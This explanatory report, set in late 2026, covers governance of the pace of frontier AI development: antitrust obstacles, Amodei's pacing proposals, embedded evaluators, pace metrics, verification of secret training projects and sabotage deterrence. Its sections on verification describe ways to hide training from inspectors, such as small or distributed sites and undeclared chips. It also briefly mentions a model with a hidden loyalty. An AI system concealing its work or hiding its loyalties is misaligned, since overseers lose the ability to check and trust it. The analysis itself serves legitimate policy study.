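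Voluntary pauses may achieve more than they seem to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back just by watching each other, without signing an agreement. American courts do not treat this as an illegal agreement, just as they allow two shops to keep their prices high if they never agree to do so. A developer can therefore announce its own pause and see what its rivals do. But if the leaders of rival companies publicly discuss slowing down, customers may suspect that they have agreed to it. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

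Felstead proposes that Congress amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason and lets the ventures limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. He also suggests that Congress exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks from antitrust law, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.

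Regulators could act faster by publishing guidance. In December 2024, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Under those guidelines, they presumed a collaboration was lawful if its members had at most 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. Neither test would help the leading AI developers much, so new guidelines would need a separate provision for safety. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. None of this guidance would stop a private plaintiff from suing.

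In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

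OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow such work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which many people cite as a model, covers technical information about threats and does not necessarily cover the speed of development or the timing of releases. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right, if companies may discuss safety without a waiver but need protection to discuss slowing down.

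### The pacing plans of autumn 2026

A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called regulation the most effective method but began with a step companies could take immediately. Under the plan summarised in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), companies would first admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Industry and democratic governments would then govern the pace of development together, while the United States sought safety coordination with China and kept its export controls. Altman and Musk joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

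The essay's only commitment was that Anthropic would admit evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as before came from a separate project that began earlier.

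The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Accenture will receive $1 billion over five years, and that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially. The fee is well under 1% of Accenture's annual revenue, so the company could survive without it, but the partners who manage the contract may still be reluctant to lose it. Publishing the contracts and letting someone else choose the evaluators would address the objection better than assurances from either side.

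Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations good choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed that voluntary accord on outside auditors in September, and it does not require anyone to slow down.

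The American and Chinese governments agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel does not limit what either country builds, but it could help if one country's agents attacked the other's computers, because a quick explanation might prevent retaliation.

On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to go much further and require companies to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and officials could block training or deployment if safeguards had not kept up with a model's capabilities. Companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators and wait before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

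Anthropic has started to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve the model's security and alignment, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to join them. Anthropic also plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days.

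The difference between a 14-day and a 90-day wait is large at Anthropic's current speed, since the company finished training at least three models between July and October. With a 90-day wait, a model finished in July could not have started research until October, when Anthropic already had a better one. A 14-day wait would probably have changed much less. Only someone inside the company could check when training had ended and what the model had done since, so enforcing either wait depends on the evaluators.

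Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his plan. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially guided by the company that is winning. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would stifle new companies. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build such AI first. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz) counters that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too, and calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

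Cooperating with China is also in some tension with cutting off its supplies. InfoCom reports that Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely. He argues that a longer American lead would give companies room to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead increases safety if the controls do not also make the two countries more hostile. If the controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety would stay at 0.4.

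### How would rivals measure the pace?

An agreement to slow down needs a measure of speed. OpenAI has suggested perplexity and published this measure for its base models over time, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had further training to answer questions or act as an agent. Perplexity measures how much real text surprises it. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

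(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, meaning it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity scores could show rivals how fast a company was improving without revealing its methods. But reinforcement learning can make a model a much better agent without lowering the perplexity of its base model. Companies would also need to use the same unpublished test text, since a model trained on the text would score too well. An evaluator would have to confirm that the company had reported the score of its newest model.

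### How would anyone find a secret project?

Evaluators can check only the projects they know about. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for hidden projects without the suspect's permission, including satellites, electricity data, customs records, financial intelligence and informers. Other methods require inspections or special hardware.

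Chips are a good place to start looking for a secret project because few companies can make the best ones. Felstead says the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML an almost total one on the most advanced machines for printing them. Investigators could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to data centres. But a register that accounted for 99% of five million chips would still miss 50,000. Smugglers may also fool inspectors, as prosecutors say they did in the Super Micro case. Chips that China makes for itself are harder for outsiders to count.

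Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and infrared cameras can detect waste heat. These methods work best on a large new site. A state could hide a smaller project in a factory or an existing data centre, where the extra electricity use would attract little attention.

Inspectors could find out what the chips in a known data centre were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show that each record came from a permitted training run. If a forbidden run used a fraction f of the chips and inspectors checked n of them, their chance of finding at least one would be

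1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips had taken part in a secret project, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of catching it. This works even in a huge data centre, but it cannot find chips that their owner never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of check, some built into chips and others relying on people. Many of the devices needed for these checks do not exist yet, or nobody has seriously tried to defeat them.

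Informers can reveal undeclared sites, but this may take years. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected this but did not understand the programme's scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. An AI project might need far fewer staff, so fewer people could inform on it. Whistleblower laws like California's would be little help in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners.

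### How large a project could stay hidden?

The table shows roughly how many chips and how much electricity a training run would need. It assumes each Nvidia Blackwell chip performs 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of its rated speed, and uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real secret project.

| Size of training run | If it takes 90 days | If it takes a year |
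|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (the EU's threshold) | 1,400 chips, 3 megawatts | 350 chips, 0.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations (California's threshold) | 14,000 chips, 29 megawatts | 3,500 chips, 7 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ operations | 140,000 chips, 290 megawatts | 35,000 chips, 70 megawatts |

DePue estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips two to three months, which implies about 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The chips would use 4 to 6 megawatts, roughly as much as a large hospital, so a state could plausibly hide such a project. Hiding 290 megawatts would be much harder. Both figures leave out the experiments that developers run before the main training, which can take more computing power than the training.

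Working more slowly reduces the electricity a project needs but gives investigators longer to find it. If they have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, a three-month project will escape notice 73% of the time and a one-year project only 28% of the time. Nobody knows the real monthly chance, which would depend on the country and on how hard investigators looked.

Better training methods would make a secret project easier to hide. Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a run that needs 14,000 chips today would need about 1,800 in two years. If development continued normally, the hidden model would by then be well behind the best public ones. But if other developers had agreed to stop at today's level, a cheat could overtake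 them with fewer chips every year, so inspections would have to get stricter the longer the pause lasted.

Developers could also spread a training run over many sites. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separate copies of a model for hundreds of steps before combining the results. With eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training while sending 500 times less data between groups, although the models were tiny by today's standards. If the method works for much larger models, twenty sites using 1.5 megawatts each could replace one using 29. The sites would be harder to spot by satellite, but more landlords, electricians and suppliers would know about them.

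Some proposals would therefore regulate very small clusters. A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would make states register and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size uses about as much electricity as three home car chargers, so states could not enforce the limit by satellite. They would have to track nearly every chip from the factory. Even that would not stop a state from running a finished model whose weights it had stolen, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

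### Would threats of sabotage deter a race?

Some people would rely on threats instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that states will sabotage any rival that races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They might start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies, and as a last resort bomb data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It recommends making clear which actions would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

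Threatening to sabotage a rival's project requires no trust and no treaty. But nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes. The saboteur must therefore notice the project in time and know where it is.

Secrecy makes it difficult for rivals to hold each other back because, as Kreps argued, progress in AI is harder to see than missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that assessments of AI's abilities are imprecise, so two states may each believe they are stronger. One state may also enter a crisis without knowing that the other has already broken into its computers.

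A simple calculation shows how often even good intelligence could mislead. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is making a secret dash, and that spies would detect a real dash 80% of the time but raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there was none. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%.

A state that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about 70% of the time, but one that waited for certainty might act too late. Inspections would reduce both risks, so deterrence, like pacing, works better when rivals are more open.

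Leaders may also have less reason to attack than Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. But leaders could still start a war if they overestimate the danger.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from role-playing. It describes 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players represented governments and technology companies trying to develop AI that would radically transform the world. Companies usually ended up racing, and often emphasised safety to governments while neglecting it internally. They tended to side with their own governments,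 and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events.

Players reached agreements to slow down, usually after a government intervened, but they often deceived one another afterwards. Good outcomes nearly always required coordination. These findings come from the memories of the game's three lead facilitators rather than a statistical comparison, and people may behave more dramatically in a game than they would in office. The games are therefore better evidence of how such an agreement could fail than of how often it would.

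### Could a leading country promise restraint?

If states might attack out of fear of what a rival will do with powerful AI, the leading country could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince others that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. This kind of restraint would not require the United States to slow down or give up its lead.

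A promise is easy to make, so breaking it has to carry a penalty. An American president who made a public commitment, for example, could lose credibility at home and abroad by abandoning it. Patell and Guest identify two problems with this. A country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about its reputation, so the penalty would have to exceed whatever an aggressive government could gain by dominating everyone else. And even if the current government is sincere, its successor may not be, or power may change the people who hold it.

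If rivals were certain that the United States would gain such power and wanted to use it against them, these measures would probably not reassure them. But real rivals are likely to be less certain. Suppose China's leaders think there is a 30% chance that decisive superiority is possible, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. Multiplied together, these make a 6% chance of catastrophe for China. If war would be a twentieth as bad as that catastrophe, and would certainly prevent it, attacking would seem worthwhile whenever the chance was above 5%. An American promise that lowered the 40% to 20% would reduce the overall chance to 3% and remove the reason to attack, even though China still distrusted the United States. (These numbers are invented for illustration.)

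Measures that make aggression harder would be stronger than promises to avoid it. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern models' behaviour, designing hardware so that models lack certain capabilities, and restricting who in government may use the most powerful systems. These measures would reassure a rival only if it could check them. Publishing a model's rules does little to reassure a government that suspects the model has a hidden loyalty, or that the other country's army has another version without those rules.
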